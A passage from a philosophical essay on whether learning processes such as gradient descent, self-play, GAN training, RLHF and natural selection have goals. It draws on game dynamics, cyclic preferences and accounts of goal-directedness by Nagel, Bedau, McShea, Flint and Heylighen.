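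Most games have both parts. Balduzzi and colleagues tested one in which the first learner's loss is x²/2 + 10xy and the second's is y²/2 − 10xy, so that

dx/dt = −x − 10y, dy/dt = 10x − y

This is the inward spiral from the discussion of Lyapunov functions, with w = 10. The symmetric part pulls the state toward the origin, and the antisymmetric part rotates it around the origin. In continuous time, the state always converges to the origin. In discrete time, each step of size h multiplies its squared distance from the origin by (1 − h)² + 100h², which is below 1 only if h is below about 0.02. Balduzzi and colleagues saw slow convergence at a step size of 0.01, slow divergence at 0.032 and fast divergence at 0.1. Without the rotation, the state would converge for any step size below 2.

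The split into symmetric and antisymmetric parts depends on the metric, as does the symmetry test for a potential, so an antisymmetric part under one metric doesn't rule out a potential under another. In the xy game, the closed loops rule out a potential under any metric.

### Updates that look ahead

Developers can make the xy game settle without changing either learner's loss. In the extragradient method, both learners take a trial step, note the slopes at the trial point, and then use those slopes to step from where they started. The trial step leads to x − hy and y + hx, so the real step gives

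new x = x − h(y + hx) = (1 − h²)x − hy

new y = y + h(x − hy) = (1 − h²)y + hx

Each update multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴, or 0.9901 when h = 0.1. Because each learner in effect allows for the other's next move, their circular path becomes an inward spiral.

Optimistic updates avoid calculating a second slope. They use twice the current slope minus the previous one, on the assumption that the slope will keep changing as it just did. The state must then include the previous slopes, much as it had to include velocities under momentum.

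The table follows four rules for 100 steps of size 0.1, starting from x = 1 and y = 0.

| Rule | Squared distance from the origin after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both learners step at once | 2.70 |
| The learners take turns | between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 0.37 |
| Optimistic | 0.37 |

When the learners take turns with step size h, x² + y² − hxy stays constant, so they keep circling an ellipse. Under the extragradient rule, x² + y² is a strict Lyapunov function, but there is still no potential. An extragradient step with h = 0.1 in this game is identical to a plain descent step with h = 0.01 in Balduzzi and colleagues' mixed game, and no smooth metric covering the origin gives that spiral a potential. So with the same two losses, the continuous-time process fails every version of premise 1, while the extragradient process meets the third version.

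Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which uses the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian to add an inward pull. In the xy game, it changes the rule to dx/dt = −y − λx, dy/dt = x − λy, with λ positive. The new rule can move a learner in a direction that raises its own loss. At x = 1 and y = −0.1, the first learner would lower its loss, xy, by increasing x, but with λ = 1 the rule decreases x at a rate of 0.9. Balduzzi and colleagues accept this because they want the pair to settle, whatever happens to each learner's loss.

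Neither remedy works everywhere. In a test limited to 250 steps, Balduzzi and colleagues found that optimistic updates converged only at learning rates between 0.3 and 1.2, while their own adjustment worked over a wider range. Legacci and colleagues report that in two-player zero-sum games where every choice has a positive probability at equilibrium, optimistic learning converges quickly if players observe their expected payoffs exactly, and diverges if they don't.

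### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks. The generator produces artificial samples, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real.

The xy game is a simple model of a GAN. Suppose that the real data are always the number 0, the generator always outputs x, and the discriminator gives any number s the suspicion score ys. The discriminator changes y to increase the fake number's score minus the real number's score, which is xy − 0 = xy, and the generator changes x to decrease it. The generator's output matches the real data when x = 0. But if both update simultaneously, x repeatedly passes 0 and goes slightly further beyond it each time.

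Balduzzi and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in real networks, using data from 16 clusters of points in a four-by-four grid. Under ordinary simultaneous training, the generator produced points from only some of the clusters, a failure called mode collapse, and later jumped from one set of clusters to another. With the adjustment, it learned to cover the whole grid within 8,000 steps. Balduzzi and colleagues compare the jumping to the circles in the xy game, but it is weaker evidence of cycling because a generator can return to an old cluster with very different weights.

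Another reader of Fowler's draft had already pointed to mode collapse as a case of machine training that isn't conservative. The example complicates the contrast between evolution and machine training because it shows that, like evolution, some machine training isn't conservative. Balduzzi and colleagues also complain that, without a single objective, developers have no direct measure of a GAN's progress, and that the substitutes help little during training.

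### Board games and the spinning top

Self-play can also cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learns to beat its own latest version would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Yet programs trained by self-play have become far better than people at chess and Go.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture the strategies of a game as a spinning top. Height stands for overall strength, and width for how much strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrow at both ends, because there are few ways to play very well or to lose to everybody.

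"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can contain very long cycles among strategies of intermediate skill. Its proof for Go uses strategies that treat their opening moves as a code. Each strategy signals its own number, reads its opponent's, and then wins or deliberately loses according to a list agreed in advance. Such strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all of them. Half a Go board has room to signal about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No serious player would use any of these strategies, and the proof doesn't show that training encounters such cycles.

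Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 artificial players for each of several games and simulated learning. They began with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. They chose the weakest winner to make the test hard. Small populations cycled in every real game. Above a critical size, which varied between games, the population nearly always reached the strongest players. In an artificial game called the Disc game, populations of every size cycled, while in a game with no cycles, a population of one was enough to reach the strongest players.

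Their theory explains why a larger training population helps. They sort players into ranked clusters. The top cluster contains the players that a Nash equilibrium of the whole game uses, the next contains those that an equilibrium uses once the top cluster is removed, and so on. If the population includes a complete cluster, any newcomer that beats all its members must rank higher, because the cluster's equilibrium mixture doesn't lose on average to any player of its own rank or below. Self-play can therefore keep increasing rank as long as the population keeps covering complete clusters. But a program that trains only against its latest version doesn't have this guarantee.

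In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found what looks like a cycle in such a program. They trained it by the AlphaZero method to play xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and made three successive versions play one another. One version won 62% of its games against a second, which won 54% against a third. The third apparently won 63% against the first, although the paper's wording of this last result doesn't fit the other two. Each pair played at least 100 games. If the number was close to 100, chance could easily explain the 54% score, so the evidence for a full cycle is weak. The standard program also became about as strong as a player of the ninth dan, the highest rank, so if its versions did form a cycle, they did so while the program was getting stronger.

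Li and colleagues instead drew opponents from an equilibrium mixture of past versions. The resulting program beat the standard one in 85% of games and was harder to exploit. An opponent trained specifically against it won 8.41% of games, while one trained against the standard program won 25.53%. The developers of OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, took a simpler precaution. They trained it mostly against its latest version but used randomly chosen older ones 20% of the time.

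Go provides a much clearer circle. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program against a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, but it loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. As Wang and colleagues point out, under the spinning-top account, comparisons involving players as strong as KataGo would be expected to be mostly transitive. The circle is among the three players rather than in the course of training, because KataGo's weights stayed fixed while its opponent learned. As with the yeast that lost to their ancestors, beating a particular rival did not mean being strong in general.

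### Evolving programs with a language model

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) measured cycles and progress in the same experiment. The experiment used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and compete to crash one another. In each round, a language model repeatedly rewrote warriors, and a search procedure kept the best warrior of each behavioural type. The overall winner became that round's champion, and the next round had to produce a warrior that beat it.

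Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds, each against one of 294 human-written warriors. The resulting warriors were specialists. Together they beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but each did so against only 27.9% on average. The researchers then did 96 runs of many rounds, each starting from a different human-written warrior, and varied how many earlier champions a new warrior had to face.

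The number of cycles (trios in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A) fell by 77% when a longer memory made new champions face up to ten predecessors instead of one. But champions became more general over the rounds at every memory length, including the shortest. Kumar and colleagues measured generality by the share of 317 human-written warriors that a champion could beat or tie. Champions could therefore cycle often among themselves while steadily improving on an outside measure that the training never used.

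The rise doesn't make generality a Lyapunov function, because it is in an average over 96 runs, and a single run could lose generality from one round to the next. The version with full memory does have a strict Lyapunov function if the state includes the list of past champions, because the list gets longer every round, but this is again the trivial clock, which only counts rounds.

Champions from runs with different starting points also came to perform more alike, doing well and badly against the same opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. This resembles plasticity, Nagel's term for a mark of goal-directedness in which a process reaches the same end from different starting points. The effect was weak and visible only across many runs. If the best-fitting curve holds, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

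### Human preferences that form a circle

A similar problem arises in the judgments that developers use to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that gives each response a score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

Suppose one rater ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form what social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. A score r that agreed with the majority would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible for the same reason that no function can increase all the way around a closed loop.

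*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, only such cycles can prevent scores from matching the majority's preferences. Without a cycle, those preferences put the responses in a single order, and any scores in that order match them. The paper also proves that in a standard model of random rankings with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

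In the simplest case, three raters each rank the responses at random, and any given trio of responses forms a cycle with probability 1/18. If there are 300 responses, they can be split into 100 separate trios, and the chance that none of these forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues' theorem also covers raters who tend to favour some responses.

This result is about a model of raters, not real ones, and a single cycle among hundreds of poor responses would hardly matter. A further theorem, more worrying for reward scores, shows that as the number of responses grows, there is also unlikely to be one that the majority prefers to every other. With three raters whose leanings stay within fixed bounds, the probability that such a response exists shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses. So the majority often has no favourite that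 could be given the highest score.

RLHF itself still does not cycle, because the reward model's scores stay fixed once developers have fitted it, and training increases the expected score. Fitting the usual model to the three raters above gives A, B and C equal scores, because each wins and loses equally often, so the reward does not favor any of the three.

Training can cycle if people's preferences shift with what the model has just written. Fowler's draft gives the example of raters who want lighter prose after reading dense jargon and more formal prose after reading something light. This example probably wouldn't produce a cycle. If style is a single number from light to dense, and training changes it continuously, it settles at a balance, as the orchids do. A cycle would need large training steps, a delay, or at least one more dimension of style.

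Some researchers have replaced the score with a game. In Nash learning from human feedback, two language models each learn to produce responses that are preferred over the other's. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) writes this as a two-player constant-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With the three raters, the equilibrium is to give A, B and C equally often. Any response then wins half of its comparisons against this mix on average. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution mixes several responses exactly when no single response has a majority against every other.

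Although no score can rank the responses, the game does rank policies by their exploitability, which is the amount by which the best rival's win rate exceeds one half. A model that always gives A loses to C in two thirds of comparisons, so its exploitability is 1/6, while the equal mixture has an exploitability of zero. But training doesn't necessarily reduce exploitability. If the two models adjust their probabilities by the replicator equation, they play zero-sum rock-paper-scissors and keep returning close to the mixtures they started with. Exploitability then rises and falls indefinitely, unless developers use something like an optimistic update.

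### AlphaZero and Fowler's concession

The reader who gave Fowler the square-root example also asked whether AlphaZero's self-play training counts as optimisation. AlphaZero's opponent changes at each step, and so does the best way to play against it. One can answer that the objective is always checkmate and only the behaviour leading to it changes. The reader said that, by the same reasoning, evolution's objective is always inclusive genetic fitness. AlphaZero did end up playing extremely well instead of cycling through strategies, but the reader considered this an interesting observation, not something the method guarantees.

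Fowler accepted most of this, agreeing that any reasonable definition of optimisation had to include AlphaZero's training and that nothing fundamental prevented a similar process on a variant game from getting stuck in a loop. Fowler also gave up a tentative idea that evolution was meaningfully different from everything else people call an optimiser. The only difference Fowler could still find was that AlphaZero's computer holds an explicit rule for checkmate, which a programmer can change.

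The reply works well against the claim that a process with a moving target has no goal, but it is less decisive against premise 1. A defender of the premise can say that AlphaZero's training has a goal precisely because it increases something, namely playing strength, and that a version stuck in a loop would have none. A counterexample to premise 1 must both circulate and plainly have a goal. Training on the Disc game circulates, but it does not plainly have a goal. People are sure that AlphaZero optimises largely because it plays so well, and a program that kept relearning the same few strategies would not give them that reason.

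The defender must still identify playing strength with some function of the weights, and the obvious candidates work poorly. Success in self-play won't do, because any program scores 50% on average against an exact copy of itself, just as mean relative fitness is always 1. Exploitability, which measures how well the best possible opponent does against a program, is attractive in theory because it is zero only for perfect play. But after KataGo had been trained by a similar method, an opponent could still beat it in more than 97% of games. Training can therefore have reduced the best opponent's win rate, which was at most 100% to begin with, by at most three percentage points.

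Results against people and older versions clearly improved. These are more promising as potential functions, but a defender would have to choose a fixed panel of opponents, and self-play doesn't use one. The xiangqi versions also suggest that such results may not improve at every step. Fowler's confidence that AlphaZero optimises therefore didn't depend on knowing a function that its training increases. If no such function exists, the defender must either deny that AlphaZero's training has a goal or give up premise 1.

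The explicit rule for checkmate doesn't help the defender here, because it scores finished games rather than weights, and rock-paper-scissors has an equally definite rule for who wins. The checkmate rule does determine who has won a game regardless of which other programs exist, whereas nothing determines a lizard's fitness regardless of which other lizards exist.

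## Whether climbing a function is enough for having a goal

The claim that SGD has a goal because it descends its loss assumes that climbing or descending a function is enough for having a goal. The standard counterexample is a marble in a bowl, which few people think has a goal. The marble ends at the bottom wherever it starts, and it returns there after any push that leaves it in the bowl, so it has both plasticity and persistence. If the bowl is filled with honey, the marble also descends a potential.

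Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that the same problem arises for many systems that settle into an equilibrium, such as a pendulum coming to rest. Another example is a gas whose molecules all start in the left half of a sealed box. They spread out until the two halves hold about equal numbers, and they do so again if a piston briefly squeezes them into a corner. Apart from tiny fluctuations, entropy rises as the gas spreads. Nagel saw that persistence and plasticity occur in nearly every process of this kind. If all of them counted as goal-directed, he wrote, the concept "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous".

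Describing the marble as if it had a goal can still produce accurate predictions. *Intentions*, a section of Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, credits the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert with showing that one can perfectly predict a rolling ball's motion by treating it as a machine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. So successfully predicting what SGD does by treating it as if it had a goal is weak evidence that it has one.

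### Nagel's extra requirement

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that the variables governing a system be independent, so that any value of one could occur with any value of the others. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and reduce the supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, its arms can take any position at any engine speed, because no law of nature links the two. But the law of gravity links the force that pulls the marble back to the force that pushed it up the side.

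Nagel did not make clear which variables had to be independent. Bedau considers six versions of the requirement and rejects them all.

| Requirement | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system. | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because gravity and the temperature, which changes the band's length, vary independently. |
| At least two independent forces restore the system. | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes. |
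| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated. | The kidneys and muscles that regulate the blood's water content fail, because each responds only to the blood. |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces. | Most goal-directed systems fail, because their corrections match the disturbances. |
| Those forces are independent apart from the link that the system itself creates. | The marble passes, because breaking the bowl removes the link. |
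| The link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct. | A pendulum passes if enough machinery intervenes, such as a device that ties its length to traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. |

The biologist Daniel McShea, whose objection is more general, sees no principled way to separate mechanisms from mere law-governed processes, since a governor and the factory that made it both obey natural laws. Nagel conceded part of this. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012), he accepted that independence is relative to the laws scientists know at the time. On this view, a system could stop counting as goal-directed when scientists discover a new law. In 1961 Nagel had also left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis, noting that before Newton people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed.

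### A small degree of goal-directedness

McShea considers the marble goal-directed, but only slightly. In McShea's "field theory", a goal-directed thing moves within a larger physical field that guides it, as the Earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle back to the beach where it hatched. The marble is a very simple case. A full measure of goal-directedness might also consider how complex the field is and how precisely the thing follows its course, and a marble would score far below a turtle.

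This answer gives SGD a goal, but perhaps only in the sense that a marble or a cooling cup of tea has one. It also doesn't support Fowler's contrast between SGD and evolution, because McShea counts natural selection as goal-directed too if the surrounding ecology stays stable for long enough.

Bedau thinks a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl lacks a goal because its return has no value, not because the marble is too simple. If an animal used a marble-like organ in a bowl-like cavity to keep its balance, the organ would move exactly as the marble does, but its return to the bottom would benefit the animal, and it would be part of a goal-directed system. If Bedau is right, climbing a function can't be enough for having a goal, because the marble and the organ climb the same functions.

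By Bedau's test, SGD belongs to a goal-directed system that includes the developers, who want a low loss. It is harder to say whom selection benefits. When fitnesses are constant, selection raises a population's mean fitness, but a population may not have interests of its own, although Bedau thinks plants and animals do.

### Functions invented after the fact

The marble at least descends a function that physicists already use. If any function will do, one can invent a suitable one after seeing the result. When billiard balls come to rest, for example, one can score their final layout 1 and every other layout 0, so that the balls have reached the maximum. *Defining optimization*, a reference page on the theory of agents, calls functions like this "trivial optimization targets". It compares them to the argument that any series of choices maximises some utility function, which scores outcomes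 by how much an agent wants them.

One can also invent a function that changes steadily along the whole path. If the balls' positions and velocities determine everything that happens next, they also determine the time remaining until the last ball stops. That time falls by one second every second from any starting state. It may differ sharply between neighbouring states, because a tiny shift can cause or prevent a collision, but by Conley's theorem, continuous functions exist for a very wide range of processes.

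Even without invented functions, a process can descend several functions that rank its states differently. Suppose that

dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −y

Both x² + y² and x² + 5y² fall along every path to the origin. The state (0, 1) is further along than (2, 0) by the first function, where their values are 1 and 4, but less far along by the second, where their values are 5 and 4. The motion doesn't determine which ranking belongs to the goal, if there is one.

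Okasha raises a similar objection to behavioural accounts in general. He argues that a process's behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined. Such accounts also struggle to explain how a salmon can be heading for its home stream when the stream has dried up. He recommends looking inside the system instead.

### An objective represented in the system

The definition of an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues depends on a system's internal workings, since it requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as one of the alternatives. As Okasha describes Dennett's view, the only question is whether it is useful to treat a system as having beliefs and desires.

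The requirement that a system contain a score excludes the marble and rules out functions invented after the fact, because neither the marble nor the billiard table contains one. SGD meets the requirement because its program contains the loss. Fowler used the requirement to exclude selection, which it does even when every type's fitness is constant.

But under this requirement, one process can have a goal while another that behaves identically does not. In the earlier example, gradient descent on the loss (w − 3)² moved w from 0 to 0.6 and then to 1.08. A program that repeatedly multiplies w by 0.8 and adds 0.6 produces the same numbers. The first program can contain a formula for the loss, while the second contains neither the loss nor the number 3. If only the first program has a goal, the difference comes from how the programmer wrote it, because both descend the same function. Hubinger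 and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

Okasha makes a slightly different suggestion, that a system might have an inner state that represents the goal, compare it with its actual state and then reduce the difference. Minsky likewise thinks that before we agree a program wants a tower, we should check that it contains something like a description of one. SGD usually has no such description of its destination. The loss scores any weights the program tries, but if the program already contained the best weights, training would be unnecessary. Whether SGD meets this condition therefore depends on whether a way of scoring states counts as a representation of a goal.

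A weaker restriction would accept any function that someone could work out from the mechanism without running it. This excludes the time left until the billiard balls stop, if simulating them is the only way to find it. It also treats the two programs alike, because one can recover the loss (w − 3)² from the second program's rule by algebra. But it readmits the marble, since one can calculate its height at every point from the shape of the bowl. It also accepts selection with constant fitness, because one can calculate mean fitness from the fitnesses and frequencies.

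### Small targets in wide basins

Alex Flint, a writer on AI safety, dropped the search for an optimiser inside the system. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a wide basin of attraction to a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². With a step size of 0.1, it moves from 1 to 1.4 and then closes in on 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 partway through, the program still reaches 1.414. (A negative estimate can send it to −1.414 instead, so the basin doesn't include every number.)

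A bottle cap fails Flint's test because it keeps water in the bottle without moving the water towards any smaller set of states. Flint says billiard balls fail too, because nudging one while they are rolling changes the final layout. This rules out the invented score for that layout. The marble passes, but Flint ranks it below a robot that pushes a ball to the bottom of a valley, because the robot could also lift the ball over a barrier.

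SGD passes the test if it reliably reaches a small set of low-loss weights after someone disturbs the weights. Selection among three types with constant fitnesses of 3, 2 and 1 also passes, because any population that includes the fittest type comes to consist almost entirely of that type, and does so again if more of the others arrive.

Readers of Flint's essay objected that whether a target set is small depends on how one describes the states. In Flint's billiard table example, if the state includes the balls' velocities, the states in which every ball is still are a tiny fraction of the total, and the balls always end up in one of them.

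The gas is a clearer case of a target whose size depends on how states are described. Suppose the box holds 10,000 molecules and the target is to have between 49% and 51% of them in the left half. If a state specifies which half each molecule is in, the target contains about 96% of all possible states, so it isn't small. If a state specifies only the percentage of molecules on the left, the target covers 2% of the range, and the gas easily meets the requirement that the target be small.

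One reader pointed out that padding a program has the same effect. If the program also resets 1,000 spare bits of memory to zero at every step, its target becomes smaller relative to its basin by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, although the program does nothing more useful. The reader suggested using the simplest description of the states, but doubted that this would make observers agree.

Flint also describes retargetability, which a system has if a microscopic change can give it a different target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball somewhere else, but no comparably small change would redirect the marble. SGD is retargetable because a programmer can change the loss. The program that multiplies by 0.8 and adds 0.6 is also retargetable, because adding 0.8 instead would take w to 4. Redirecting selection generally requires a larger intervention, such as removing malaria from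 the region in the sickle-cell example.

| Restriction | Marble | SGD on one loss | Selection with constant fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system explicitly represents the objective. | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The mechanism reveals the function without a run. | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The target is small relative to the basin. | Passes weakly | Passes if training is reliable | Passes |
| A microscopic change can alter the target. | Fails | Passes | Usually fails |

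Explicit representation and retargetability separate SGD from the marble, but a process can descend a function without having either. Both also tend to separate SGD from selection with constant fitness, which climbs mean fitness without cycling. Fowler could base a contrast between training and evolution on either property, but that contrast would not depend on the lizards' cycles.

### Improvement as the mark of learning

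Gershman (2025) makes a related claim in *Subjective functions* that learning differs from other kinds of change because it improves performance, as measured by an objective function, at least on average or in the long run. Wear and tear also changes a robot over time, but Gershman doesn't count it as learning because it doesn't improve performance.

Whether climbing a function is enough for having a goal depends on which functions count as performance. Wear steadily increases the number of scratches on a robot, and the only reason we don't call that an improvement is that nobody wants scratches. Gershman's criterion therefore needs a standard of performance that doesn't come from the change itself. For SGD, the developers set that standard when they choose the loss.

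Gershman doubts that a single ultimate objective, such as reproductive fitness, can account for all intelligence, and proposes that an agent choose its own goals by how far their rewards will exceed its expectations. If an agent expects a reward of 4 for finishing a maze that is worth 10, the maze scores 6. Once the agent has learned to expect 10, the maze scores 0, and a puzzle worth 5 from which the agent expects 2 becomes more attractive, because it scores 3. Each goal gives the agent something to improve at, but learning what a goal is worth removes the reason for choosing it. Gershman has not yet developed the proposal into a practical algorithm.

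In *Learning Beyond Optimization*, Ran (2026) argues that a system can learn without an explicit objective, but concedes that many learning rules that seem to lack one descend a hidden energy or Lyapunov function under certain assumptions. One example is Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together.

Ran's alternative is a simulated network that monitors its own activity. A variable called stress builds up when the activity slows down without forming a stable pattern. When stress passes a threshold, the network's connections change for a short period and become fixed again. In the simulation, stress repeatedly built up, peaked near the start of these periods and declined over hundreds of steps. When Ran let the connections change all the time, the network remained stable but had no distinct episodes of change.

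Stress isn't a Lyapunov function, because it rises again between episodes. But the simulation is weak evidence of learning without an objective, because Ran gave the network no task on which it could improve. Ran describes what the network learns as a repeatable pattern in when and how its connections change. Ran also set a standard for the network by choosing which kinds of activity raise stress. The model ends a period of change early if stress hasn't fallen enough since the period began, so a single number still determines which changes continue.

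## Whether a process can have a goal without climbing a function

A process that has a goal but doesn't climb any function of its state would be a counterexample to premise 1. For example, a night watchman checks four doors in turn, one every 15 minutes, and then starts again. After an hour he is back at the first door, so no function of his position can have risen throughout the round. His employer cares about the longest time that any door has gone unchecked, but that doesn't keep improving either. It rises to 60 minutes, drops to 45 when he checks that door, and rises again. Yet the watchman has a goal, and he would return to his round if someone called him away.

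Premise 1 covers processes in general, so it applies to the watchman's round even though the round isn't adaptive. The idea behind the premise, that some states should count as further along than others, isn't specific to adaptation.

### A cycle as a target

Engineers give robots goals that consist of repeating an activity. *A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations* (2017) describes a limit cycle as the natural way to encode a recurring activity in a robot. In *When the goal is to generate a series of activities* (2019), a simulated robot arm had a single motionless target. With friction alone, the arm came to rest bent to the right or left. A different rule made both resting positions unstable, and the arm settled into a cycle that kept revisiting them.

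The process used earlier to illustrate Conley's theorem is a simple case of a cycle that attracts nearby paths. If r is the state's distance from the origin and θ is its angle, the rule is

dr/dt = r(1 − r²), dθ/dt = 2π

so the state goes round once per unit of time. If a push moves it from the circle r = 1 out to r = 2, it is back at 1.05 after one lap and 1.01 after two. If a push moves it in to 0.5, it is at 0.84 after one lap and 0.97 after two. The process therefore has persistence. It also has plasticity, because it reaches the same circle from every starting point except the origin.

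The function (1 − r²)² falls from 9 to about 0.01 in the first lap after the outward push, and it is zero on the circle. But it doesn't determine the motion round the circle. If we replace 2π with −2π, the state circles the other way, and if we replace it with 0, the state moves straight to the circle and stops there. The function falls at the same rate in all three cases, so it doesn't represent the goal if the goal is to keep circling.

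No other function of the state can keep rising around the cycle. The angle θ increases along the cycle, but it has to drop by 2π at some point in each lap if every position is to have only one angle. Counting the laps removes the drop, but the result is no longer a function of the state, just as a taxi's odometer reading isn't a function of where the taxi is.

A defender of premise 1 could divide the round into separate goals. The watchman heads for the second door, and his distance from it falls until he gets there. Then he heads for the third. But this doesn't explain why he leaves the second door once he reaches it. He leaves because his goal is to make the whole round.

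The defender can also adopt the weakest version of premise 1, which requires only a function that never decreases along any path and increases along at least one. A process with an attracting cycle meets this requirement, because such a function increases as the process approaches the cycle. So does the watchman, who gets closer to his route whenever he is off it. But so does selection that approaches a cycle, as in Mobilia's model of rock-paper-scissors with mutation, so the defender would have to give up premise 2 for those populations.

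An attracting cycle doesn't correct every disturbance. If a push moves the state a quarter of a lap ahead, it stays that far ahead. Such a lasting change can be compatible with persistence, and *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an uncorrected change of direction is useful. The researchers studied Lenia, a computer model in which the cells of a grid update according to their surroundings and some patterns of active cells glide across the grid while keeping their shape. They put four such patterns in ten environments containing regions from which the patterns received no information. Overlapping with one of these regions could destroy a pattern, and three of the four tended to turn away, although nobody had designed them to.

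To find out why, Cool and colleagues blocked small patches at every point of each pattern. Many of the disturbed patterns recovered their shape but then faced a new direction. Large turns happened only after long recoveries in which the shape was badly distorted. The fourth pattern was too fragile at the front to survive long enough to turn. Cool and colleagues suggest that the patterns' goal, if they have one, is to keep their shape, and that the patterns can avoid danger because nothing restores their heading.

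### Goals as attractors

*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) defines a goal as an attractor of a system far from thermodynamic equilibrium. The system automatically compensates for any disturbance that leaves it in the attractor's basin, the set of states from which it reaches the attractor. Heylighen argues that this explains persistence, plasticity, and other traditional marks of goal-directedness, such as negative feedback.

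An attractor can be a cycle as well as a point. *Attractors* (Heylighen, 1998), a page on Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the example of a clock. A pendulum that swings freely comes to rest at its lowest point, but one driven by a spring settles into the same regular swing wherever it starts. On this account, a cycle can be a goal just as a point can, so premise 1 is false in every version that requires a function to keep rising.

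The restriction to systems far from equilibrium is meant to exclude the marble in a bowl. It also seems to exclude a worse case, death, which *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) describes as an attractor from which an organism can't escape. Few people would call death the organism's goal. A living body has to take in energy to stay as it is, whereas a dead one drifts towards equilibrium.

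Cool and colleagues object that the restriction also excludes Lenia, whose rules contain no energy. They would prefer to measure goal-directedness by the shape of a system's attractors and basins. The restriction similarly leaves the status of SGD unclear, because the computer that runs it needs electricity but the rule that changes the weights contains no supply of energy.

With or without the restriction, a cycle isn't a goal just because it is an attractor. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports attractor cycles in the output of language models that paraphrase a text repeatedly. A system in the basin of such a cycle returns to it after small disturbances, but it is hard to see why returning to the same few wordings should be a goal. The watchman's round is different because someone wants it done. Still, a single cycling process with a goal is enough to make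 premise 1 false.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) treats goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining organisation to preserve or recover the conditions it needs to continue. Such a goal is to stay within limits, for example to keep body temperature between about 35 and 40 degrees, the range given in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*. No quantity has to rise while the temperature is in that range, but if the temperature leaves the range, its distance from the range should fall. This kind of goal therefore fits the weakest version of premise 1 but none of the stronger ones.

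### Five processes compared

The table compares five processes on a plane, each described by how the distance r from the origin changes. "Potential" means a potential in some smooth metric on the whole plane. A Lyapunov function is non-trivial if it never rises along any path and falls along at least one.

| Process | dr/dt | Rotation | Potential | Non-trivial Lyapunov function | Persistence | Plasticity |
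|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent in a round bowl | −r | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inward spiral | −r | Steady | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attracting cycle | r(1 − r²) | Steady | No | Yes, but it stops falling on the cycle | Yes, except in timing | Yes, except from the origin |
| Neutral orbits | 0 | Steady | No | No | No | No |
| Outward spiral | r | Steady | No | Yes | No | No |

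On the neutral orbits, a push from r = 1 to r = 1.5 leaves the state circling at 1.5 forever. Zero-sum rock-paper-scissors behaves the same way, so it lacks a goal by both Nagel's standards and premise 1. Fowler's conclusion is right about these populations if persistence is necessary for having a goal, but the reason is that selection doesn't correct disturbances. The watchman also follows a closed loop, but he corrects disturbances.

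On the outward spiral, a push from r = 1 to r = 1.1 opens a gap of 0.1, which grows to 0.27 after one unit of time. The state doesn't return to any course, yet r² rises at every moment. Strictly climbing a function is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for persistence. (Rock-paper-scissors populations that spiral outwards are a different case. Frequencies can't go below zero, so these populations all approach the circuit round the edge, which can itself count as a target.)

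If a process returns to an attractor from all nearby states, Conley's work implies that some continuous function decreases along the way. Anyone who thinks a goal requires an attractor must therefore accept the weakest version of premise 1, but they don't need it, because they can check for the attractor directly.

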